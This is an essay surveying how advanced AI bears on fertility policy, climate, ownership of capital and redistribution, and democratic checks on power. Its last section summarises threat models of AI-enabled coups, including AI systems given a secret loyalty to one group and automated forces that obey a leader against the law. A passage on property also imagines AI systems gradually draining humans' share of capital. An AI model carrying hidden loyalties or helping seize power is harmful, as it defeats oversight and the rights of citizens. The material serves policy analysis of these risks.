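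Demographers can forecast total population more accurately than births. In 1990 the UN projected the population of 2025 to within 4%, because most of those people were already alive or soon would be. But Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, and the actual number was 230,000. Demographers can therefore estimate the number of 20-year-olds in 2045 fairly well, but not the number in 2075.

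| Year | Age of a child born in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2038 | 11 | Ord's median date for transformative AI |
| 2045 to 2049 | 18 to 22 | The child starts work |
| 2056 | 29 | World population peaks (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick) |
| Mid-2080s | Late 50s | World population peaks (UN) |
| 2094 | 67 | The child reaches today's full US retirement age |

Until the mid-2040s, extra births make the burden on existing workers heavier, since children need support too. Suppose a child costs the state 10 units a year for 20 years and then pays in a net 15 units a year for 45 years. Ignoring interest and the child's own pension, the state gains 475 units. If machines take over nearly all work before the child gets a job, and the state finds no other way to tax the proceeds, it loses 200. With a 40% chance of that, the expected gain is 205. In the formula for a policy's value, V1 is therefore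 below zero here, because the costs come before AI does and the returns come after. (This counts only public money. Most parents do not have children to improve the budget.)

### Sumner's event horizon

Sumner distrusted population forecasts long before AI was a consideration. When he was young, his mother took him to hear Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, and by the time he was studying economics, Ehrlich's predictions were already proving wrong. He also points to China, where the birth rate plunged before the one-child policy began in 1980, then rose, and did not return to its 1980 level until 1993. After the government dropped the policy, births rose briefly and then fell steeply. He remarks that someone who knew only the dates might think the policy was meant to encourage births.

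He still cannot find a logical flaw in the pessimists' case, since none of the apparent causes of low fertility looks likely to go away. But he gives up on forecasting because of AI. If AI progress slows sharply, the pessimists may be right. If robots do almost all the work, he can imagine people having so much entertainment that they want even fewer children. He can equally imagine technology making parenthood cheap and pleasant, and large families giving meaning to people who no longer have jobs.

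Birth rates are probably the best case for the unpredictability argument, because even the direction of AI's effect is unknown. A government that pays for more births in 2027 to have more workers in 2047 may badly need those workers or have no economic use for them. But Sumner leans towards the view that superintelligence may not be possible soon, and his warning against budgeting for a lottery win also applies to a finance ministry that plans pensions on the expectation that robots will support the old. The warning applies even if nobody can predict how many children people will want in a world full of robots.

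### "2100 is not a real year"

Alexander goes further in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022). He says it is completely false that underpopulation could drive humanity extinct. He agrees that it could make life unpleasant in some countries, but considers this a minor problem. In the projections he uses, China's population falls from 1.4 billion to 800 million by 2100, and Japan's from 125 million to 70 million. East Asia would still have 50% more people than in 1920, when Americans and Europeans were terrified by the size of its population.

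Some of Alexander's projections now look out of date. He expected population to keep rising for about 80 years and growth to reach zero a little after 2100, whereas the UN now expects the peak in the mid-2080s and Fernández-Villaverde expects it three decades earlier. But his main argument does not depend on these projections. He thinks a technological singularity, a change so profound that speculating about what follows is pointless, will probably come before 2100, most likely through AI and otherwise through genetic engineering for intelligence. He gives a 5–10% chance that neither will bring one about by then. He writes that "2100 is not a real year" and compares worrying about underpopulation then to worrying about underpopulation on Mars.

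The argument is much weaker for the 2040s. Alexander says that even 2050 is starting to look unreal, but he puts the odds that it "happens" at about even. If so, a child born in 2027 has roughly an even chance of starting work in a recognisable economy, which is too likely for a government to ignore. He may well be right about 2100, but that is little help to someone designing a pension system.

He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a singularity. Ageing is a problem because it causes a shortage of workers, and mass unemployment caused by technology would be a surplus of them, so people who worry about both "have to choose one or the other". This is right about the economy as a whole in any one year, but less convincing for particular jobs. AI that replaces accountants and programmers might not be able to lift a frail man out of the bath. Because AGI is defined by cognitive work,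 people might still have to do such physical work for some time after it arrives. A country could then have unemployed graduates and a shortage of carers at once. The two problems might also come one after the other, with labour scarce in the 2030s and plentiful in the 2040s.

Alexander is also fairly relaxed about innovation. He reads the research on scientific productivity as suggesting that the number of researchers must grow about tenfold each century to keep progress at the same speed. With no growth in their numbers, science would slow to 10% of its present pace, and he finds it hard to worry that a population 30% smaller would bring that to 7%. But if he is right about the slowdown to 10%, it is a good reason to care whether AI can do research.

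### The case for worrying about the year 2300

In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) look much further ahead. They write for longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of future generations and usually worry about sudden disasters such as pandemics or AI takeover. Geruso and Spears ask what would happen without any disaster if the population followed the UN's projection to 2100 and each country's fertility then settled at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020.

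About 120 billion people have been born so far. On this projection, fewer than 30 billion more would follow, so about four-fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born. Yearly births, around 140 million in 2022, would fall below 20 million in 2345, a level last seen in the ninth century. The exact fertility rate has surprisingly little effect on the total number of future births. Yearly births would fall below 20 million in 2495 at the South American rate of 1.8 and in 2235 at the South Korean rate of 1.0, but in every case only 20 to 30 billion more people would be born.

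The concern about falling birth rates is that a much smaller population would be poorer and easier to wipe out, not that people would stop having children altogether. Fewer people means fewer specialists and fewer new ideas, and ideas are unusually valuable because everyone can use them at once. Some costs also stay the same however many people share them. If ten billion people each paid 0.1% of their income to deflect an asteroid, they would raise twice as much as ten million equally rich people paying 50%.

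The obvious objection is that no fertility rate is likely to last three centuries. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, accuses the chapter of dismissing out of hand the possibility that future generations will want different things. The chapter does allow for this, citing a statistical forecast that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10% chance of a reversal. Its evidence for pessimism is that in the 27 countries with good records where women's lifetime average fell below 1.9 children, it has never risen above 2 again. This is a strong pattern, but it covers only women born since 1950, a short period from which to forecast the twenty-third century.

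Alexander suggests one way the trend might reverse. The Amish have about seven children per family, few leave, and their population doubles every twenty years. If nothing changed, they would make up nearly half of all Americans by 2250. Geruso and Spears reply that high-fertility groups have also been having fewer children, and that many children leave their parents' culture. They report that differences between groups raise the average by only 4% in populations with fertility below 3. Alexander's calculation is a joke about extending trends, but it is a fair objection to both sides, since the Amish trend has lasted longer than most.

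AI is the larger gap in their argument. They grant that robotic wombs and synthetic nannies might one day replace the work of raising children, or that minds without human bodies might live the lives that matter. But they question whether anyone should be confident that this will happen within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has collapsed, and write that "depopulation could win the race".

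Depopulation could come before transformative AI, but only if AI takes much longer than a century or society becomes unable to build it for some other reason. Ord's unusually wide 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI ends about a century from now, and on Geruso and Spears's own figures the world would still have billions of people then. Geruso and Spears are more persuasive when they ask for research. Studying why fertility falls costs little, and they compare the present state of knowledge to climate science in the 1960s, when scientists knew that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but not what to do about it.

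They have much less to offer a government that wants more births now. Sweden spends about twice as large a share of its GDP on family benefits as the United States, yet Swedish fertility was 1.76 and American fertility 1.73 in 2018, and both were 1.70 a year later. They conclude that no known policy has produced a large, lasting change. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a later summary of the chapter, Geruso repeats that there are no ready solutions. Efforts to raise the birth rate therefore achieve little whether or not AI arrives, which is a better reason to give them low priority than the event horizon.

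### What remains if machines do the work

In a lecture that Thompson quotes, Fernández-Villaverde said that only fertility and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, matter right now, and that "everything else is noise". He calls himself a techno-optimist and thinks that if computers and robots do many jobs and produce a lot of growth, that growth will help pay for pensions and make the transition much easier.

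He worries about losing things that money from AI cannot replace. He and his wife often visit an English village whose pub, where neighbours met, recently closed as the population declined. School closures in Philadelphia have likewise taken away gyms that neighbourhoods used for social events. He also gives what he calls a crazy forecast for Thailand. If its fertility stayed at 0.8 for two centuries with no immigration, its population would fall from 63 million to about two million. The country would have to close 98% of its hospitals, even if robots could staff them, because hospitals in empty provinces would have no patients.

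Some groups would also shrink much faster than others. Fernández-Villaverde expects Catalan to die out as a working language, because Catalans have few children and most immigrants to Catalonia speak other languages. AI translation might speed this up by making small languages less necessary, or it might help people keep them alive. People who want their language or village to survive have reason to care about births in their community, even if they think robots will run the economy.

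Geruso and Spears believe that a good life has value for the person who lives it, though they set this belief aside in the chapter. On that view, a smaller population is a loss no matter how rich it is, because fewer people get to live good lives. Automation doesn't make up for that loss unless AI systems themselves have lives worth living. Someone who thinks ethics concerns only people who will exist anyway sees no such loss, and forecasts about AI won't settle the disagreement.

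Capable robots would make elder care cheaper, but many old people want company more than efficiency, and those with no children or siblings have fewer relatives to keep them company. If AI made society rich and left many people without jobs, they could have more time to look after their parents.

### What happens if they don't

If AI falls short of expectations, the shortage of workers will arrive as expected, and governments won't be able to correct it quickly because the twenty-year-olds of 2047 have to be born in 2027. Spain already gives an idea of the political effects. Fernández-Villaverde says younger Spaniards resent the taxes that support a growing number of pensioners, and that right-wing voters under 50 prefer the radical party while those over 50 prefer the mainstream conservatives. Immigration can fill some of the gap for one country but not for the world, and Thompson points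 out that it often provokes a populist reaction.

Governments have faster options than trying to increase births. They can raise the retirement age, train carers, admit more workers or merge half-empty schools. The UN Population Fund recommends such adaptation over a narrow focus on raising or lowering fertility. Adaptation also suits uncertainty about AI, because a government can lower the retirement age again if automation makes everyone rich. A subsidy for having children that pays off only through taxes collected after 2045 is much riskier. Cheaper childcare or housing might still be worthwhile for the parents who get it next year.

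### Schmidt's bet on climate

On 1 October 2024, at a summit on AI and energy run by a think tank he funds, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was asked whether AI's demand for energy could be compatible with climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, Schmidt said the goals would be missed anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He conceded that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers* adds that he suggested better batteries and power lines, but said that AI's enormous needs would outweigh such measures and that conservation would not be enough.

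The headline of Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) restated this more strongly as "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". Schmidt's words are a little milder, but they still amount to a solution argument. *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* describes them as part of a pattern among technology leaders and as an excuse for the industry's rising emissions.

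Schmidt has a good case that the most ambitious goal, keeping warming to 1.5°C, is lost. *1.5C Here We Come* (2024), a blog post quoting the journalist John Timmer, gives the UN Environment Programme's estimate that fewer than four more years of emissions at the 2023 level would use up the allowance for that goal, which means by 2028 at the latest. But the difference between 2°C and 3°C matters just as much if the world misses 1.5°C. And if the world is failing because it is badly organised, better technology may not be enough. Even if AI designed a cheaper power line, people would still have to approve it, pay for it and allow it to cross their land.

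He also leaves out a third option, in which a government lets companies build data centres but requires them to pay for clean power. This would slow some projects, and he might count it as constraining AI, but it is very different from stopping them.

### What data centres use and what AI might save

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in *Energy and AI* (April 2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. These figures include data centres that do no AI work. The IEA estimated that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to 300 million by 2035 in its main projection and 500 million in its fastest-growth projection. The world emits around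 40 billion tonnes a year, so even 500 million would be little more than 1% of the total. The emissions matter more where data centres cluster and utilities keep old coal plants open to supply them.

Against this, Stern and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, for example by getting more out of wind and solar power and by speeding the spread of electric cars. That compares with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of extra emissions from data centres and AI. The IEA also found that existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035 if they spread widely.

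On these numbers, Schmidt is right that holding back AI would do little for the climate, but there is less support for the idea that AI will solve the problem. The savings Stern and his co-authors describe come to roughly 6–9% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions, which would be welcome but would leave more than nine-tenths in place. The savings are also estimates of what AI could do if people used it well, while the 2024 electricity figure is for power already used. AI can just as easily help an oil company find more oil. Stern and his co-authors want governments to steer AI towards uses that cut emissions, and the IEA warned that nothing yet ensures the wide adoption of those uses.

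People who expect superintelligence will reply that all this concerns ordinary software, and that a far more capable system might deliver cheap fusion or much better batteries. That is possible, but nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely it is, and what happens to the climate in the meantime still matters.

### Why delay costs more for carbon than for births

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and warming rises roughly in proportion to the total people have ever emitted, by about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year for twenty years while it waits for AI, it adds 800 billion tonnes and about 0.36°C. Inventing a perfect energy source after those twenty years would stop further warming but wouldn't undo the warming that had already happened. Geruso and Spears similarly point out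 that in the year after the world reaches net-zero emissions, the carbon dioxide already in the air will still be there unless somebody pays to remove it.

Advanced AI might make carbon removal affordable. At $100 a tonne, removing 800 billion tonnes would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of the world's annual output. If AI cut the price to $20 and made the world economy ten times larger, the total would be $16 trillion, or between 1% and 2% of annual output. So the solution argument has some merit here, as it does for the debt. But somebody would have to choose to pay, and removal would not bring back species that had gone extinct or people who had died in heatwaves in the meantime. A melted ice sheet would take a very long time to regrow.

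Low fertility also leaves a lasting gap in the population, but its economic cost depends on whether anyone needs the missing generation's labour. If machines can do the work, most of that cost disappears even though the gap remains. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, keeps trapping heat whether or not machines replace workers. Wealth would reduce the harm, since richer people can afford air conditioning and sea walls, but it would not stop the warming.

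The unpredictability argument is weaker for climate than for births. Sumner can't tell whether a world of robots would need more children or fewer, so he can't say whether policy should try to raise or lower birth rates. But hardly anyone doubts that emissions should be cut. Extra carbon dioxide would be a burden in nearly any future with people in it, even if a very rich society could easily cope with it.

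Kuruc (2026) argues in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that falling birth rates help the climate far less than widely believed. Geruso and Spears explain that population changes too slowly for lower fertility to solve the problem. Governments aim to cut emissions to net zero within a few decades, and over that period even a large change in fertility barely alters the number of people alive.

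## Who owns the wealth: do saving, taxes and redistribution still matter?

Who owns the wealth from AI partly determines whether it pays for pensions or carbon removal. Elon Musk expects there to be so much wealth that nobody will need to care who owns it. On a podcast in January 2026, he told people not to "worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because it wouldn't matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that he expects AI and robots to give everyone a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income". Elsewhere he has called this "universal high income".

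Even if Musk is right about the abundance, the universal high income he predicts would have to come from taxes on the owners of the machines or from their donations. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, remark that a basic income fixed as a percentage of GDP might deserve the name "universal high income" if GDP exploded. Musk's prediction therefore depends on that percentage, which voters and politicians would have to argue about, as they do the rest of the budget.

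Savers also have more to lose by following Musk's advice if he is wrong than by ignoring it if he is right. Someone who puts away $10,000 a year for 20 years at a 5% return ends up with about $330,000. If Musk is right, that person has given up some holidays and a better car, but if he is wrong, someone who followed his advice reaches old age without that money. Musk says he is more optimistic than most people.

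### Why ownership might matter more

The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that capital, by which he means factories, data centres and software as well as the money that buys them, will by default become more important after AGI. He says it is surprisingly hard to buy results with money today, because exceptional people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often more attached to their work than to their pay. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project to building a working aeroplane. After AGI, anyone who could pay for the chips could run many copies of an AI as good as the best human researcher. Money would then buy more, while people without it would lose their main source of income, selling their labour.

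In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When production needs both people and equipment, each extra unit of capital earns less as the rich accumulate more of it, just as a third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands. Workers also become more valuable because they have more equipment to use. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, and the rest has gone to labour.

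Machines that can replace workers remove this correction. An owner can add robots without finding people to operate them, so the return on capital holds up however many robots there are, and nearly all income eventually goes to owners. Trammell and Patel say wages could still be very high while making up a tiny part of total income. Rudolf makes the harsher assumption that most of today's paid work would have almost no market value.

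Income would then be distributed much as wealth is, and wealth is far more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. For shares in listed companies they estimate well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help build robots or run data centres.

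### Two households

Suppose two households each earn $80,000 a year in wages. The first has $50,000 in savings and the second has $500,000, and both get a return of 5% a year after inflation.

| Situation | Income of first household | Income of second household | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have wages | $82,500 | $105,000 | 1.3 |
| Wages end | $2,500 | $25,000 | 10 |
| Wages end, each gets a basic income of $30,000 | $32,500 | $55,000 | 1.7 |
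| The same, after 30 years of reinvesting all returns | $40,800 | $138,000 | 3.4 |

While both households earn wages, the second has only 27% more income than the first because of its savings, but once wages end it has ten times as much. If each household then spent $30,000 a year and received no basic income, the first would run out of money in less than two years and the second in about 37.

The basic income prevents that hardship and closes most of the gap at first. But if both households live on it and reinvest their returns, their savings grow 4.3-fold over thirty years while the payment stays the same, so the gap widens again. If the payment also grew by 5% a year, the ratio of their incomes would stay at 1.7, so the rule for raising the payment matters as much as its initial size.

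The example assumes that both households earn the same return, but the poorer one would probably earn less. If the richer household earned 7% and the poorer one 5%, after thirty years of reinvestment the richer one would have almost 18 times as much capital, up from ten times at the start. Trammell and Patel expect such a difference to persist because large investors can buy into young private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In the past, new founders have often become richer than families with old fortunes, but this would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that rich families owned and passed on to their children.

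The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones in recent decades because they could import equipment and employ underused workers more productively. If workers were no longer needed, each country's relative income would stay roughly proportional to its starting capital. Natural resources would help a few countries, but they account for only about 5% of the world's income. A government can tax its billionaires to pay its citizens, but a country with neither capital nor billionaires would depend on foreign generosity. Rudolf thinks the result could look like a global caste system based on country of birth.

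### Would work really lose its value?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. That would happen if people had no comparative advantage in any task. Otherwise, it would happen only if capital kept earning more than savers demand, however much capital there was. Albrecht supposes that savers want a return of 3% to 5% a year. But rapid progress makes machines obsolete, and if they lose 30% of their value each year, new ones must earn about 33% before anyone wants to build more. He thinks capital's share could well rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

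This is a good argument against the extreme prediction, but a smaller shift would still change a lot. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, workers' total income would stay the same, while capital owners' income would rise to three and a half times its current level.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If enough tasks are always still too complex for machines, people will always have work and their wages may rise forever. Nobody knows whether such tasks will run out.

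The date of full automation matters too. Trammell and Patel don't predict one, but they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers give a 25% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2058, and a 50% chance by just after 2100. The researchers answered in 2023 and AI has advanced quickly since, so those dates may be too late. Even if full automation came decades sooner, many people now in their fifties would spend much of their retirement in an economy where savings work as they do now.

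### The "permanent underclass"

Some people in Silicon Valley have concluded from these arguments that they have only a few years to get rich before everyone's economic position is fixed and anyone who hasn't is stuck in a "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander replied in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an Astral Codex Ten post for well-off people who worry about ending up less rich than a future oligarch. He joked that they would be fine even if a few people captured everything. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case was owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

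In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander argues that if the economy grows a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in shares today would have $2.5 million. He adds that people with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of all wealth. In the United States, he says, government already redistributes about 25% of income and charity another 2%.

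An ordinary portfolio would reach $2.5 million only if it kept pace with the economy, which it might not do if most of the growth took place in private companies. But even if it lost nine-tenths of its share of the economy, it would be worth $250,000, ten times its starting value. The larger risk is that people in the industries AI affects first could lose their incomes long before the economy has grown a hundredfold. Alexander admits that their hardship "might continue longer than you can remain solvent", and he recommends having savings for that period, which is the opposite of Musk's advice.

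Many readers of Alexander's first post doubted that people without capital could count on others to support them. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that once nobody needs human labour, politics alone would set everyone's income, and a government could halve the payments of people with the wrong opinions. Another replied that 236 billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth, and that one of them might be enough to make everybody rich. Several readers had little faith in such promises. Rudolf draws on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. That history gives little hope of equality, but Alexander's argument depends only on a transfer far smaller than the ones rich democracies already make, so he and Rudolf could both be right.

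Alexander and Rudolf also worry about different things. Rudolf accepts that strong enough AI could provide material comfort for everyone, but he fears a society that stops changing because nobody can rise by talent or effort, and where people's importance depends only on what their parents owned before AGI. His best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". He writes that he would be sad if a reader responded by taking a job in finance, and he has since complained that people keep reading the essay as a discussion of whether to save.

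One comment on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that differences in wealth matter less once everyone is rich, since a nice house is much better than a cheap flat, but nobody can do much with a whole planet that they can't do with half of one. This is convincing for comfort, but less so for things that remain scarce however rich everyone is, such as the most beautiful beach or influence over what society does with its resources. Someone who cares about those things has reason to care how wealth is divided, no matter how much of it there is.

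### Would property survive?

Both sides have mostly assumed that someone who owns shares before AGI will still own them afterwards. Another of Alexander's readers argued that if the present political order survives, citizens can vote themselves a basic income and won't need savings, and that if it collapses, it is hard to see why anyone would respect their property rights.

The dilemma leaves out the case in which savings would be most useful, where institutions protect shareholders but do little for everyone else. That case resembles the present, since the law protects shareholders rather well and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth.

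Owners could also lose their capital gradually. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* compares today's investors to French nobles before the revolution. Revolutionaries took the nobles' property by force, but the post also imagines some nobles making the laws and finances so complicated that the others lost their property legally. AI systems that understood markets better than any person might do something similar. A commenter on *Capital in the 22nd Century* considers this the default outcome, with the human share of capital falling to roughly zero. If so, spreading ownership more evenly among people would do little good, because a public fund relies on the same shareholder rights as a private investor.

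### Public ownership and basic income

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income gives citizens cash and leaves the capital with its owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can pay out the dividends. Universal basic capital gives each person their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. If a company moves abroad, its shareholders still receive dividends, but the government may lose the taxes that fund a basic income.

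Critics of basic income fear that the rich would stop paying for it once they no longer needed workers. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour is not highly valued. But these people live among relatives and workers who vote and pay taxes, and many of them worked for decades themselves. Their treatment is therefore only moderately good evidence of how a state would treat a whole population it didn't need.

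Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 to create a sovereign wealth fund. It would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies through a one-time 50% tax paid in shares. He justifies this in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* by saying that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. The fund would hold roughly $7 trillion and send every American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026).

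Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. Fortune (2026) objects that OpenAI and Anthropic make no profit. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." His reply answers the worry about losses, but the fund would still have to sell shares to make the payments in any year without enough dividends.

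A payment of $1,000 can't replace a wage. The fund would have to be thirty times larger to pay the $30,000 in the example above, as it would be if AI made the companies thirty times more valuable. A public stake in AI companies is good insurance because it pays a great deal if AI takes over most of the work and the owners get the gains. It pays little if the technology disappoints, but then most people would still have jobs. However, competition might pass the gains to the companies that use AI and leave little for those that make it. Investors might also doubt that a 50% tax would happen only once, in which case they would put less money into the next generation of companies or start them in other countries.

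People who wouldn't go nearly as far also support the idea. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* notes that the company didn't say where the money would come from, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested a 2.5% tax on companies above a certain valuation. Vice-President Vance said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers this "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

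### What can wait

A basic income is probably the easiest of these measures to postpone. In 2020 the US government began sending money to most households within weeks of Congress passing the law. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their income to encourage them to work. Rudolf objects to waiting because people could lose their power over the state. He wants them to lock in its benevolence while they can still strike and it still needs their skills.

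Taxes on capital are harder to time. Albrecht argues that introducing them early would hurt the people they are meant to help. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a tax makes them save less, firms end up with less equipment, and wages fall. He adds that an international agreement wouldn't solve this, because people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it. His argument is a serious reason for caution while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages become a smaller part of income. His calculation also covers only wages, so it leaves out whatever workers would get back from the revenue. Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth, though they admit it would also slow growth, by more than it would today. They consider large inheritances a particularly promising target, because people seem to care less about what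 they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so a tax on bequests probably reduces saving by less.

They see a different danger in delay, which is that capital could quickly concentrate in one low-tax country. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. With a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. With a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and then nobody could pressure it into a tax agreement. If they are right, governments have to negotiate before any country gets that far ahead, and such talks are slow even in ordinary times.

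A public fund falls somewhere in between. If it buys shares at market prices, waiting is costly only if investors are underestimating AI, since the price already includes the growth they expect. If it takes shares as a tax, the price matters less than whether the state can still enforce the tax once companies have become very rich and powerful. Either way, a government could set up the fund now with a small stake and decide in advance that payments to citizens will rise with GDP.

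## Checks on power: would superintelligence end democratic politics or make today's institutions decisive?

Plans for sharing the wealth from AI assume that citizens can still influence their government. Some writers on AI risk expect superintelligence to end that influence, which would mean that voters now debating tax rates will soon have no say in them. Others have similar fears but conclude that the laws, courts and armies in place when superintelligence arrives could determine who holds power for a very long time.

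### The argument that democracy would end by default

Liberal democracy, in which law and individual rights limit an elected government, works only while nobody can overpower everyone else. A president who defies a court needs officials to carry out the illegal order, and a general who wants to seize power needs troops. According to the argument, superintelligence would remove these limits. First, one actor would get it before the others and gain an advantage nobody could contest. Then machines would do the fighting, policing and administration, so that actor would no longer need many people to cooperate.

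Suppose a defence agency builds the first superintelligence and the official in charge refuses to hand it over. Congress could pass a law demanding it, but nobody could enforce that law if the official's systems could defeat the army. Elections might continue, but only as long as the official allowed them. The argument holds even if the AI has no bad aims of its own, because the official needs an AI that obeys perfectly. It also applies whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system.

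People who make this argument see two possible ways to avoid this outcome. One is for many actors to have AI of similar strength, but this would require slow progress and wide sharing of the technology, and wide sharing would also help terrorists. The other is for the AI to refuse orders that violate people's rights. Its developers would have to train it to do so under public scrutiny, before they became strong enough to keep inspectors out. Even then, an AI that protected today's form of democracy forever might stop anyone from replacing it with something better.

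The weakest premise is that the leader's advantage would be uncontested. Rivals are often close together, and in 2025 *The realpolitik AI* described China as only months behind the United States. How much a few months matter depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two rivals improve along the same path, one of them six months behind. The leader is always twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects growth to accelerate so much that even a small lead could become decisive.

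But 64 times the capability does not guarantee victory. A weaker state with nuclear weapons can still threaten a stronger one, and rivals who see the gap opening have strong reason to act before it is too wide. A contested outcome with several powerful actors therefore seems at least as likely, so "by default" is too strong.

Competition between states does not protect the citizens inside them. Two dictatorships with AI armies could hold each other in check for decades. Democracy also needs a balance of power within each country, which existing institutions can help maintain.

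### Seizing power without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a sudden seizure of power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys. Or a small group could keep to itself the AI systems that are best at planning, hacking and weapons design.

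All of these reduce the number of people who have to agree. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of refusing or talking. With ten people, the chance that nobody does is about 90%. With a hundred it is 37%, and with a thousand it is about 1 in 23,000. The example assumes people decide independently, but soldiers tend to do what the soldiers around them do. Still, it shows how much protection comes from requiring many people to cooperate.

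The programmer Jordan Fisher calls this protection an implicit guardrail. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) argues that employees refuse illegal tasks or report them, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders. He is probably too confident about the soldiers, since Chinese troops fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989 and other armies have done the same. But commanders have had to worry that their troops might refuse, and a fully automated force would remove that worry.

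No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about how it would work. Such a coup would also require far more automation than armies have today. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its level at that time, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. Fisher expects governments to automate their forces because rivals are doing it and machines would be cheaper. The US military costs more than $800 billion a year, so any politician looking for savings will consider automation.

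The rules that would matter here resemble ordinary administrative law. They cover who may give orders to an automated unit, whether its software must reject unlawful orders, and who can inspect the software's training for hidden loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Hadshar wants more than one branch of government to have the best AI, and Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to keep up with an automated executive branch. A Congress that relied on human staff alone could hardly supervise an executive branch with the equivalent of millions of officials working around the clock.

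Congress could pass such rules after the army had been automated, but by then the people who would normally enforce them might have been replaced. Fisher adds that a war would make safeguards politically very hard to demand, and a country that waits may have to write them in wartime. Acting early also helps because nobody yet knows which party's president will command the automated army. Fisher recommends designing the system on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and each party can more easily imagine the other's candidate in that role.

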